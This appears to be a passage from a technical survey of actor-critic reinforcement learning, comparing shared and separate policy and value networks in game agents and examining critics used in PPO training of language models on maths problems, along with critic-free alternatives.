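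The argument depends on the requirement to distinguish as few situations as possible. A larger shared layer could store both the correct action and the number of parts left, which would make both outputs exact. The two tasks compete only if the layer lacks room for both kinds of information or training discards one.

To see what happens in practice, Garcin and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a network's hidden activations and several other quantities:

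$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent and grows as one becomes more informative about the other. The table shows the changes for PPO agents on Procgen when the actor and critic have separate networks instead of a shared one. $Z$ is the activations at one step, and $Z'$ is those at the next.

| Information about | Measure | Actor | Critic |
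|---|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in | $I(Z;L)$ | −20% | +35% |
| the return that followed | $I(Z;V)$ | +37% | +41% |
| the action taken between two successive steps | $I((Z,Z');A)$ | +23% | −48% |
| the activations at the next step | $I(Z;Z')$ | −96% | +324% |

The changes mostly fit the assembly-line argument. The separate critic contains more information about the level and what comes next, while the actor contains more about actions. The percentages are relative to the shared network, so a large percentage may partly reflect a small starting amount. Two related algorithms showed the same general pattern.

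Information about the level matters because it limits how badly a policy can overfit. If values lie between $-D/2$ and $D/2$ and there are $|L|$ training levels, the gap between the average return on training levels and on all levels is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)}$$

where $Z_A$ is the actor's activations. With values between −10 and 10, 200 levels and 1 unit of information, the bound is 2. Identifying every level perfectly takes $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ units if the levels are equally common, and raises the bound to 4.6. This is only an upper limit, so an actor that recognises its levels may still generalise well.

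### Why the actor gained information about value

Surprisingly, the separate actor in the table had 37% more information about the return, even though no value loss trained its network. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The actor might have become better at extracting value information from its observations, or the policy might have been collecting observations that contained more of it.

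Dividing the information in the activations by the information in the observations helps distinguish between these explanations. The actor retained 89.3% of the available value information in the shared design and 90.1% in the separate one, a difference well within the error. The information in the observations had increased, which favours the second explanation.

The critic can influence which observations the agent collects because its advantage estimates guide the policy update. A baseline alone doesn't bias that update, so any consistent bias most plausibly comes from the bootstrapped part of the estimates. A better policy also reaches different states, which could change the observations even if the critic adds no bias. But Garcin and colleagues found a similar effect when performance fell. When they added MICo, a training objective that arranges hidden states by differences in value,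 to the critic, the observations usually became more informative about value and the agent's score generally dropped.

The estimates are rough. The method measures distances to each sample's three nearest neighbours, using 4,096 steps per agent, or about 20 for each of the 200 training levels. Each observation is an image of 12,288 numbers, and distances in that many dimensions are a poor guide to what two images have in common. The estimated information was sometimes lower in the observations than in the activations computed from them, which is impossible for the true values, so the researchers capped the ratio at 100%. They report that other distance measures and numbers of neighbours gave broadly similar results. Like a probe, the method can't show whether the output layer uses the information.

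### Should the networks be separate?

Studies disagree about whether separate policy and value networks help when the input is an image. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, report that sharing features between the policy and value function is critical in Procgen. According to Raileanu and Fergus, the agents with fully separate networks in that study did far worse and made no visible progress on many games. They attribute this to the policy's sparse and noisy training signal. Value errors provide a denser signal, which helps the early layers learn useful features.

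Garcin and colleagues found that separate networks improved scores on both training levels and new ones. The extra parameters don't explain the gain, since the separate design also beat a shared network with four times as many parameters.

The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, the shared network was trained for three passes over each batch of data, the separate actor for one, and the separate critic for nine, so the comparison changes the training schedule as well as the architecture. Cobbe and colleagues had found that one pass is usually about right for the policy, whereas the value function benefits from more. Varying the schedule and architecture independently would show how much of the gain comes from separating the networks.

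Phasic policy gradient (PPG), the algorithm that Cobbe and colleagues introduced, is a compromise. It trains separate policy and value networks with PPO, but the policy network also has an auxiliary value head. After several rounds of PPO, an auxiliary phase trains the policy network to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_{\text{aux}}(s) - \hat V)^2\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

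where $\hat V$ is the value target and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the action probabilities have moved. The first term puts features useful for value into the policy network, and the second keeps the policy's behaviour nearly unchanged. PPG learned from significantly less experience than PPO in nearly every game. Auxiliary phases that came too often made it worse.

A PPG agent has two value estimates, and only the one from the separate value network is used to compute advantages. The auxiliary head exists to train features, so explaining its output would not explain how the critic influenced the policy.

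Cobbe and colleagues also tested a single-network version, in which the value loss can change the shared layers only during the auxiliary phase, not during ordinary PPO training. This worked almost as well as two networks. Someone interpreting a shared network should therefore check which losses changed the shared layers, and when, because the architecture alone doesn't show this.

Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC, replaces the auxiliary value head with one that predicts advantages, because advantages depend less on the level than values do. A variant, IDAAC, also trains the policy's features so that a second network can't predict which of two observations came first in an episode. The scores below are averages over all Procgen games, as a percentage of PPO's score on the same set of levels.

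| Method | Extra training for the policy network | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPG | predict value | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | predict advantage | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | predict advantage and hide the order of observations | 132.2 | 163.7 |

The advantage methods did best on new levels, although PPG did best on the training levels. In a more controlled comparison on four games, DAAC generalised better than an otherwise identical version that predicted value in the policy network. It also did better than a single network that predicted both value and advantage. These results support the claim that training the policy's features on value can hurt generalisation, though Raileanu and Fergus say they lack a firm theoretical explanation for why advantages work better.

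PPG still generalises much better than PPO, even though it trains its policy features on value. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to varied data. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* notes that PPG's auxiliary phase uses all the data from several policy phases, and Garcin and colleagues combined data from 32 phases. When they varied the amount of data, both the agent's score and the value information in the actor rose only with large, varied batches. Extra updates mainly added information about which level the agent was in. With data from many levels, a feature such as distance to the goal can predict value in all of them, while a background colour helps in only a few.

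*DNA* (2022) also transfers knowledge from a separate value network to the policy network, but uses only the current batch. It argues for separate networks on the grounds that policy learning is noisier than value learning and benefits from different training settings. Cobbe and colleagues note that sharing is often unnecessary when the input has few dimensions, so these results may not apply to a critic with only a few input variables.

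### The wall and the coin

The two outputs can also disagree when they share most of a network. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still runs and jumps competently but no longer pursues the reward.

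They then examined the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had learned to predict reward from the surroundings where the coin used to appear.

To compare the critic with the actor, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An actor seeking the states the critic valued most should have stayed there or come back. Instead, in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through to the right.

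Langosco and colleagues describe this as two different proxy goals, "move to the wall" for the critic and "move right" for the actor. A simpler description is that the two outputs extrapolate differently. PPO's actor doesn't use the critic's output to choose an action, and training episodes ended at the coin, so neither output was trained on states on the far side of the wall. Moving right had been useful almost everywhere else. Langosco and colleagues also note that other goals could explain the agents' behaviour in their experiments.

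Langosco and colleagues also made gradient-based attribution maps of the value estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. But the signs of the attributions were hard to interpret, as "Understanding RL Vision" had also found, and buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value. The researchers therefore used only the size of each attribution and concluded that the wall seemed more important, though the coin might still matter somewhat.

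Attribution is especially hard to interpret once the coin has moved. The coin and the wall always appeared together in training, like the correlated features discussed earlier. An attribution map of a frame with only one of them therefore shows how this particular network extrapolates. Comparing images with and without the coin gives more direct evidence.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to collect it at test time. Repeating the image comparison on those agents would show whether the critic changed along with the actor.

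### Testing one network with two heads

Most of the evidence on how policy and value features differ comes from agents with separate networks, so it doesn't show how two heads divide the features of one shared layer. Langosco and colleagues studied a shared network but compared its outputs, not the features behind them. A researcher can examine those features by comparing the directions each head reads and then removing features one at a time.

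Let $h$ be the activations of the last shared layer, and suppose that each head is a single linear layer:

$$V = w^\top h + b, \qquad \ell_a = u_a^\top h + c_a, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\ell_{a'}}}$$

Adding the same vector to every $u_a$ leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so the individual vectors $u_a$ shouldn't be compared with $w$. The policy depends on differences such as $d = u_{\text{jump}} - u_{\text{right}}$. If $w$ and $d$ are nearly parallel, the features that raise the value also favour jumping over moving right.

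Two outputs can rely on related information even when their directions are perpendicular. Suppose the layer has two units, the value estimate depends only on the first, and the choice between jumping and moving right depends only on the second. If the two units have a correlation of 0.9 across states, so do the two outputs. The correlation between the outputs is therefore worth reporting along with the angle between the directions.

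The next step is to remove a feature with direction $v$, using the same projection as in the earlier CoinRun experiment. The value then changes by

$$-\frac{(v^\top h)(w^\top v)}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

and replacing $w$ with $d$ gives the change in the preference for jumping. If the feature is in an earlier layer, or the heads have hidden layers of their own, the researcher has to run the rest of the network again and compare the outputs.

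In an invented example, an agent has two actions, jumping and moving right. The end wall, a gap and an enemy are in view, and each has its own feature. The value is $4 + 4 - 2 = 6$, where the wall adds 4 and the enemy subtracts 2. The preference for jumping is $-2 + 3 + 1 = 2$, where the gap adds 3 and the enemy adds 1.

| Feature removed | Value | Change in value | Probability of jumping | Change in probability |
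|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | | 0.88 | |
| End wall | 2 | −4 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Gap | 6 | 0 | 0.27 | −0.61 |
| Enemy | 8 | +2 | 0.73 | −0.15 |

The wall affects only the value, the gap affects only the policy, and the enemy affects both. If Langosco and colleagues are right about their agents, removing a wall feature should lower the value at the end of a level but barely change the probability of moving right.

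A change of 4 in value can't be compared directly with a change of 0.61 in probability. One can instead divide each value change by the standard deviation of the critic's estimates, measure each policy change by its KL divergence, and compare both with the effects of removing random directions from the same activations. Averaging the sizes of the changes over many states prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling.

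A large change in preference can barely move a probability that is close to 0 or 1. If the preference for jumping were 8, removing the gap would reduce it to 5, but the probability of jumping would fall only from 0.9997 to 0.993. The table should therefore also report the change in preference.

The researcher should make these measurements on a fixed set of recorded states, because an agent with an edited network may visit different ones. The edit also changes the policy whose value the critic is meant to estimate. Removing a buzzsaw detector, for example, could raise the value estimate near a buzzsaw while making the agent more likely to hit it. The new estimate shows what the value head was using, but it doesn't predict the edited agent's return.

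Researchers can compare separate actor and critic networks by editing the input both receive and recording both outputs, even though the networks share no internal feature to remove. For example, removing the coin from a frame tests whether the policy and the value estimate each rely on it.

### Attention heads and the score display

Some agents have attention weights that show which parts of the image they use. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, trained Atari agents with four attention heads. Each head gives a weight to every location in the image and passes a weighted summary to a recurrent network, which outputs both the policy and the value. Locations with weights near zero contribute almost nothing to the summary.

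The heads usually focused on the player, enemies, power-ups and the score, which Mott and colleagues describe as important for calculating the value. In the racing game Enduro, one head scanned the horizon for cars and then tracked them, while another mostly tracked the player's car and the score. The recurrent network receives all the summaries and produces both the policy and the value, so the maps alone can't establish that the first head serves the policy and the second the value.

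The removal test can show how much the policy and the value estimate each rely on an attention head. A researcher could replace the head's summary with its average over many frames and record how much the action probabilities and the value change. Mott and colleagues tested the policy's response to an edited image by inserting a fish into Seaquest at a time and place where none would normally appear. The agent moved towards the fish and fired at it. Recording the value estimate during the same test would show whether the critic also responded.

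### Looking for value inside a policy network

An actor might compute its own estimate of value even when the critic is a separate network. In *finding the estimate of the value of a state in rl agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for such an estimate in PPO agents that play two-player Pong. They mostly studied an agent with separate convolutional networks for the policy and the value.

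One of their methods needs no value labels. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so if a position is worth $f(s)$ to one player, the same position seen from the other side, $s'$, should be worth $-f(s)$. They trained a probe to minimise

$$\big(f(s) + f(s')\big)^2 + \alpha\Big[\big(1 - |f(s)|\big)^2 + \big(1 - |f(s')|\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term enforces this symmetry. The second stops the probe from giving every state a value of 0.

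The method found value-like directions in late layers of the critic, but not in the policy network. In some layers it found directions that tracked which side the ball was on or approaching. The loss function helps to explain why. A probe that outputs 1 when the ball is on the opponent's side and −1 when it is on the player's own side has zero loss. A correct value probe would output 0.2 and −0.2 for a nearly even position, for a loss of $1.28\alpha$. Whenever the game is close, tracking the ball's position therefore gives a lower loss than estimating the value accurately.

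Probes trained on the critic's outputs did find value in the policy network, but this is weak evidence that the policy uses a value estimate. The critic rated most positions as nearly even until the ball had passed the agent, so a probe could match many of its labels by detecting a missed ball. Dumas and colleagues also did not measure how closely any probe matched the critic or the actual returns.

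Garcin and colleagues' results suggest that an actor's activations can contain a lot of information about return without any value training, because the observations contain it. To show that a policy uses a value estimate, a researcher would have to shift the activations along the probe's direction while keeping the ball's apparent position fixed. The action probabilities would then have to change in a way that the ball's position can't explain.

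## Critics used to train language models

When developers use PPO to train a language model on maths problems, a second network, called the critic or value model, reads the unfinished solution and estimates how much reward the finished one will earn. The critic usually starts as a copy of a language model or a reward model, with an output layer that produces one number instead of predicting the next word.

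### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, set out the usual formulation. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Each action leads to exactly one next state, the same text with the token added. The reward is 0 until the model stops, and then 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. There is no discounting, so the value is a probability:

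$$V^\pi(s) = P(\pi \text{ finishes with a correct answer} \mid s)$$

A value of 0.3 means that about 30 of 100 continuations by the current model would reach the right answer. Because the transitions are fixed, all the uncertainty comes from the model's own sampling, as in state E of the five-state example. The fixed transitions also let a researcher find the action value of a candidate token simply by adding it to the text and running the critic again.

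The "present model" includes its sampling settings. Sampling temperature controls how random the token choices are, and Kazemnejad and colleagues use 0.6 for training and 0.35 for testing. A critic trained at 0.6 should therefore be checked against rollouts at 0.6. The researchers also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, so the value includes the risk that a response is cut off before it is finished.

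*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The value is therefore $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of success, so a critic output of 0 means a 50% chance of success.

The value stops being a simple probability when the reward includes a penalty. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original version, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If this penalty is part of the reward, the value becomes

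$$V^\pi(s) = P(\text{correct} \mid s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_k)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_k)\big)\Big]$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success and about 500 tokens still to write, with an average divergence of 0.02 per token. With $\beta = 0.05$, the expected penalty is 0.5 and the value is only 0.1. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the penalty in the policy's loss instead, which keeps it out of the value.

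A length penalty has a similar effect. For their largest model, Shen and colleagues adjusted the reward to favour shorter correct responses on prompts the model usually answered correctly, and trained the critic on the adjusted reward. A low value from that critic could mean that the solution is likely to be long, even if it is likely to be correct.

### Critics, reward models and process reward models

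A reward model, usually trained on human preferences, scores a finished response. In maths, a program that checks the final answer can replace the reward model. A critic predicts the score a partial response will receive, averaged over the ways the current model might finish it.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Its training labels come from people who judge the steps or from rollouts. If people label the steps for correctness, its scores can differ sharply from a critic's. When every step so far is correct but the model nearly always fails at the next one, the steps deserve high scores even though the value is close to 0. The value can also be close to 1 after an error, if the model nearly always corrects it. Labels from rollouts are closer to values, but they depend on the model that produced the rollouts and become outdated as training changes it.

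*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) argues that critics are also safer than process reward models, because a critic serves as a baseline and doesn't change what the model is trained to achieve. This is true of the baseline, but when $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage estimates also bootstrap from the critic's predictions, which can bias the update.

### Testing PPO critics with rollouts

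Rollouts from the middle of an episode are easy to run with a language model, because a researcher only has to feed the unfinished text back to the model. Kazemnejad and colleagues used such rollouts to test PPO critics for two models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B. The models had trained on either MATH, a set of competition problems, or GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The main analysis covers the larger model on MATH. The researchers estimated the reference value at each step of a solution from 256 rollouts, with a standard error of at most 0.03.

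The critic often gave high values to nearly hopeless states and low values to promising ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell within 0.05 of a reference value computed from 256 rollouts. The critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%, while averages of nine fresh rollouts were correct 70% to 90% of the time. Even a perfect critic would be counted wrong about 11% of the time when the true value was 0.5, because the reference value is noisy.

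They also sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance (20%). Yet its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally suggest a well-trained critic.

A high explained variance can hide poor ranking, as in the earlier example of neighbouring game states, and here differences between problems could be the reason. If the chance of success has a standard deviation of 0.35 across problems but only 0.05 across the possible next steps, a critic that predicts each problem's average chance of success and ignores the steps has an explained variance of 0.98. Kazemnejad and colleagues did find that most steps barely change the chance of success. But near-ties between steps can't fully explain the critic's poor ranking, because estimates from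 nine rollouts identified the best step much more often than the critic did.

The critic's errors grew as solutions progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory, whereas later steps are more varied. Another possible reason is that a solution's true value moves towards 0 or 1 as the solution nears its end, so a critic that kept predicting the average for the problem would also become less accurate. Comparing the critic's errors with the errors from predicting that average at each position would help separate the two explanations.

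VinePPO drops PPO's critic and estimates the value at each step from nine rollouts. The rest of PPO stays the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of more accurate values. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO with both models on both datasets. On MATH, it matched PPO's best result in a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds of the time with the larger one, although each training step took up to five times as long.

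The advantages from these rollouts can reveal where a solution went wrong. One problem gives $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. When the model decided to work out $f(4)$ instead of finding the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$, its estimated chance of success fell by 0.6. But in an easy problem about adding fractions, two routine and correct steps had advantages of −0.3 and +0.4. If each value came from nine rollouts, the difference between two values could have a standard error as high as 0.24, so both advantages may be mostly noise.

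### Biased starts and fading rewards

PPO critics did even worse when models began to write very long solutions. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. With ordinary PPO, the responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell. The answer checker ignored the reasoning and did not reward short responses, so the researchers examined the advantages. Tokens near the start of a response had consistently higher advantages than later ones.

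They traced this to the common practice of starting the critic from a reward model. A reward model is trained to score only complete responses, and it tends to give lower scores to less complete text. A critic that starts from one therefore outputs values that rise through the response even when the chance of success doesn't change. Suppose the true value is 0 throughout, but the critic's estimate rises from −0.8 at the first token to 0 at the last. With $\lambda = 1$, the average advantage is then +0.8 for the first token and 0 for the last, so PPO reinforces early tokens because of their position alone. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this bias drives the model towards shorter responses.

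The other fault is that the final reward counts for less the further a token is from the end of the response. In generalized advantage estimation with $\gamma = 1$, the reward's weight for a token $n$ steps before the end is $\lambda^n$. At the usual setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, this is about 0.006 for 100 tokens and practically zero for 1,000. In a long response, the critic's training targets for early tokens therefore consist almost entirely of its own estimates at later tokens.

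Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, addresses each fault separately. Before the main training, it freezes the model, samples responses and trains the critic on their rewards. During the main training, the critic learns with $\lambda = 1$, so every token's training target includes the full final reward, while the model's advantages use a lower $\lambda$ to limit noise. With responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on AIME and VC-PPO scored 41.9%. With a pretrained critic, response length no longer collapsed.

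VC-PPO scored 29.4% without separate settings for $\lambda$, which Yuan and colleagues treat as evidence that the separation matters. However, this result is identical on three of four measures to their result for a model with $\lambda = 1$ for both the critic and the policy. If it is the same run, noisy advantages caused the drop, not a fading reward.

A later system from the same company, ByteDance, provides a clearer comparison. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both remedies and added others, including a $\lambda$ that depends on the response length $l$:

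$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The table shows AIME 2024 scores for the full system and for versions without one of the components that affect the values or advantages.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate $\lambda$ settings | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
| VAPO | 60 |

The model still depends on the critic under the length-dependent setting. VAPO uses $\alpha = 0.05$, which gives $\lambda = 0.998$ for a response of 10,000 tokens. The weight of the final reward is then $0.998^{10{,}000}$, or about two in a billion, at the first token, and it is more than a third only over about the last 500 tokens. For most of the response, the advantages depend on changes in the critic's estimates. Shen and colleagues use the same formula with $\alpha = 1.5$, which gives the final reward a weight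 of about half at the first token. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore strongly affects how much the critic's errors matter.

### Training without a critic

Many developers avoided these problems by dropping the critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage:

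$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

If two of eight responses are correct, each token in those two gets an advantage of +1.73 and each token in the other six gets −0.58. A failed response may contain nine good steps and one bad one, but the tokens in all ten steps get −0.58. The group average estimates only the value of the prompt, not the values of the states within a response.

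This simplicity saves a lot of computing resources. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic and its optimizer need 112 GB of memory, which doubles PPO's total. The group average also gives an accurate baseline for each problem, which critics had failed to do. The results from *VinePPO* help explain why the loss of detail seemed to matter so little, since the critics it tested ranked steps nearly at random and so provided little useful detail.

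Group averages also have drawbacks. Training has to wait for the slowest response in each group. If all the responses to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the computation is wasted. With only one response per prompt there is no group to average, and methods that average over the whole batch penalise failure on a hard problem as much as failure on an easy one.

This overhead grows with response length, which is one reason critics attracted new interest in 2026. Shen and colleagues cite two other systems from that year, SAO and CompactionRL, that train large models using PPO with one response per prompt. Critic-free training was still widely used.

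### Critics that write before they score

Shan and colleagues use complexity theory to argue that ordinary critics are weak partly because they have to produce the value in a single pass through the network. A transformer of fixed depth can solve only a limited class of problems, known as $\mathsf{TC}^0$, in one pass. Researchers have constructed decision processes whose value functions are as hard to compute as any problem solvable in polynomial time, and most theorists believe that some polynomial-time problems lie outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. A transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can solve all polynomial-time problems.

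The argument shows that some value functions are too hard for an ordinary critic, if the theorists are right, but the value of a half-finished maths solution may not be one of them. Shan and colleagues therefore also froze one model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to estimate its chance of success. Ordinary critics had similar errors at every size, and their accuracy varied a lot between random seeds.

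One alternative to ordinary critics is a generative critic, which reads the problem and the partial solution, writes an assessment, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10 that represents the chance of success. Its prompt also includes the size of the model it is judging and that model's recent average success rate. The critic is first trained on example assessments written by GPT-5, then with reinforcement learning using a reward of $1 - (R - \hat v)^2$, where $R$ is the actual result and $\hat v$ is the score divided by 10. Generative critics had lower errors than ordinary ones at every size, and their errors fell as size increased.

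GPT-5 estimated the values poorly, with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. Removing the information about the model being assessed raised these errors to 0.164 and 0.058. GPT-5 could presumably judge most of the mathematics, but a value also depends on what the model being assessed will do next.

Shan and colleagues also tested how often each critic picked the best of several possible next segments:

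| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The generative critic is clearly better, but it still chooses wrongly two times out of three when there are eight candidates. Its scale may be part of the problem, because a single score can't show a difference of less than 0.1, and many steps change the chance of success by less than that.

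Better value estimates modestly improved the trained model. The model trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% across six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO and 50.2% for GRPO. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks. Each training step took about 2.1 times as much computation as a step of standard PPO.

### Better training for ordinary critics

Shen and colleagues kept the ordinary one-pass critic and changed how it was trained. One of the two obstacles they found was a lack of long, correct responses to train on. Before training, only 5.0% of their 35-billion-parameter model's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 steps. A critic pretrained only on the early responses would therefore have almost no examples of long successes, so they pretrained theirs on responses from models of different strengths. This critic was more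 accurate early in the main training, though it had also been pretrained on five times as many responses.

The other obstacle was the new output layer, which had only 2,048 weights but produced over 99% of the squared gradient in the first ten updates. Training code usually shrinks the whole update when the gradient is too large, so this layer slowed learning in the rest of the network. Shen and colleagues gave the layer smaller initial weights and raised the limit on gradient size from 1 to 10.

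The table compares S3AC with the best critic-free method tested in each setting. Each score is an average over several benchmarks, and the benchmarks differ between models.

| Model | Responses per prompt | Best critic-free method | S3AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | 40.4 | 43.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 16 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
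| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 8 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 1 | 70.4 | 80.9 |
| Intern-S2-397B | 8 | 85.1 | 87.3 |

With one response per prompt, both critic-free methods improved the 35B model at first and then made it worse, while S3AC kept most of its gains. S3AC took 27% to 40% more time per training step than the main critic-free method. Shen and colleagues did not systematically repeat the runs with different random seeds.

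Some of the improvement comes from problem selection rather than better advantages. In every row except the last, S3AC also uses the critic to choose which problems to train on. It converts the value of the prompt into a chance of success, combines this with the model's past results on the same problem, and favours problems with a chance near 50%. Without this selection, the 35B model scored 79.0 with eight responses per prompt, so most of the gain in that setting remained.

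These results weaken the claim that one-pass critics are fundamentally too limited, but they don't refute it. Shan and colleagues saw no benefit from increasing critic size up to 14B, whereas Shen and colleagues' 397B critic fitted its training data better than their 35B critic. But the 397B critic also had more data, and the two critics estimated values for different models. A fairer test would be to train a one-pass critic and a generative one on the same broad data, with Shen and colleagues' output-layer settings.

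Other methods try to limit the damage from a bad critic. AsyPPO combines the estimates of several small critics. EVPO, the method tested on Sokoban earlier, uses explained variance to determine when to rely on the critic.

### What these critics respond to

Problem difficulty is the clearest influence on a critic's values. Shen and colleagues found that the values their critic gave prompts, before any response, rose with the average results of separate rollouts. This affects how the model learns from failure. Failed responses longer than 20,000 tokens all earned a reward of −1, but their average advantages were close to 0 on hard problems and below −1 on easy ones.

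Critics can also respond to progress within a solution. In one example from Shen and colleagues, the value rose when the response narrowed the answer to a few candidates, including the correct one, and rose again when it settled on the correct answer of 4/5. In another, the response calculated 0.1622 and matched it to the option 0.1614, and the value jumped from well below zero to near zero, which corresponds to about a 50% chance of a correct answer.

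These curves are illustrations, and each has more than one possible explanation. The critic may be responding to the correct answer, or to the phrases a model uses when it settles on any answer. To test this, a researcher could replace 4/5 with another candidate at the point where the response settles on it, leave the other words unchanged, and run the critic again. If the value still rises as much but rollouts from the edited text mostly fail, the critic is responding to the phrasing rather than to whether the answer is correct.

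Researchers should also check how much a critic relies on response length and token position. Yuan and colleagues' first critic tracked position because of how it was initialized, but a critic could also learn such a pattern from data. If 95% of long responses fail, length alone predicts failure well, but it becomes a bad predictor as the model learns to use long responses well. To measure this dependence, researchers can predict the critic's estimates from the token position and the problem's average success rate, and see how much variation remains. Adding neutral filler to a solution would test the effect of length directly, as long as rollouts confirm that the filler doesn't change the chance of success. Researchers should test repetitive text separately. A model stuck in a loop rarely reaches an answer, so a good critic should lower its estimate when a loop begins, but not when a solution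 restates an equation for a good reason.

### Does the written assessment explain the score?

A generative critic writes out its reasons, which seems to solve the problem of interpretation. In an example from Shan and colleagues, the model had to find where two curves have parallel tangents. The critic scored the correct early steps at 0.6. When the model then dismissed a valid solution, the critic's output identified the mistake and the score was 0.1. Shan and colleagues describe this credit assignment as interpretable, but they present only one case.

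The method used to train these critics does not ensure that the text they write explains their scores. The reward depends on whether the score is accurate and whether the program can read it. A critic could learn to judge a solution by its length, write a plausible paragraph about the algebra, and earn the same reward as one that checked the algebra.

Testing the explanation requires changing one thing at a time:

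| Change | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|
| Correct the mistake that the assessment names, and leave the rest of the solution alone | The score rises about as much as the success rate in rollouts |
| Keep the solution, but edit the assessment to say that the step is valid, and let the critic continue from there | The score rises |
| Change only the average success rate given in the prompt, say from 0.29 to 0.60 | If the score moves, the assessment mentions the success rate |

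The second change tests whether the score depends on the written text. If the score stays at 0.1, the critic probably based it on the solution and not on the text. The third tests whether the score depends on anything the assessment doesn't mention. Since the critic samples its text, each version has to be run many times. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 50 samples of each version give a standard error of 0.04 for the difference.

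### When the language model is itself a Q-function

Rafailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a language model trained on human preferences is implicitly a Q-function, even if its training involved no critic. The argument starts from the goal of earning as much reward as possible minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best policy for this goal has the form

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

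Here $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are the values under the best policy, including later penalties. Therefore, $\beta$ times the change in a token's log-probability is an advantage.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Summing the equation over a whole response gives its total reward minus $V^*$ of the prompt. Both responses share the same $V^*$ of the prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares them, and the method needs neither a reward model nor a critic. If the only reward comes at the end, the sum up to any earlier token equals the change in $V^*$ since the prompt, which a researcher could plot as a value curve.

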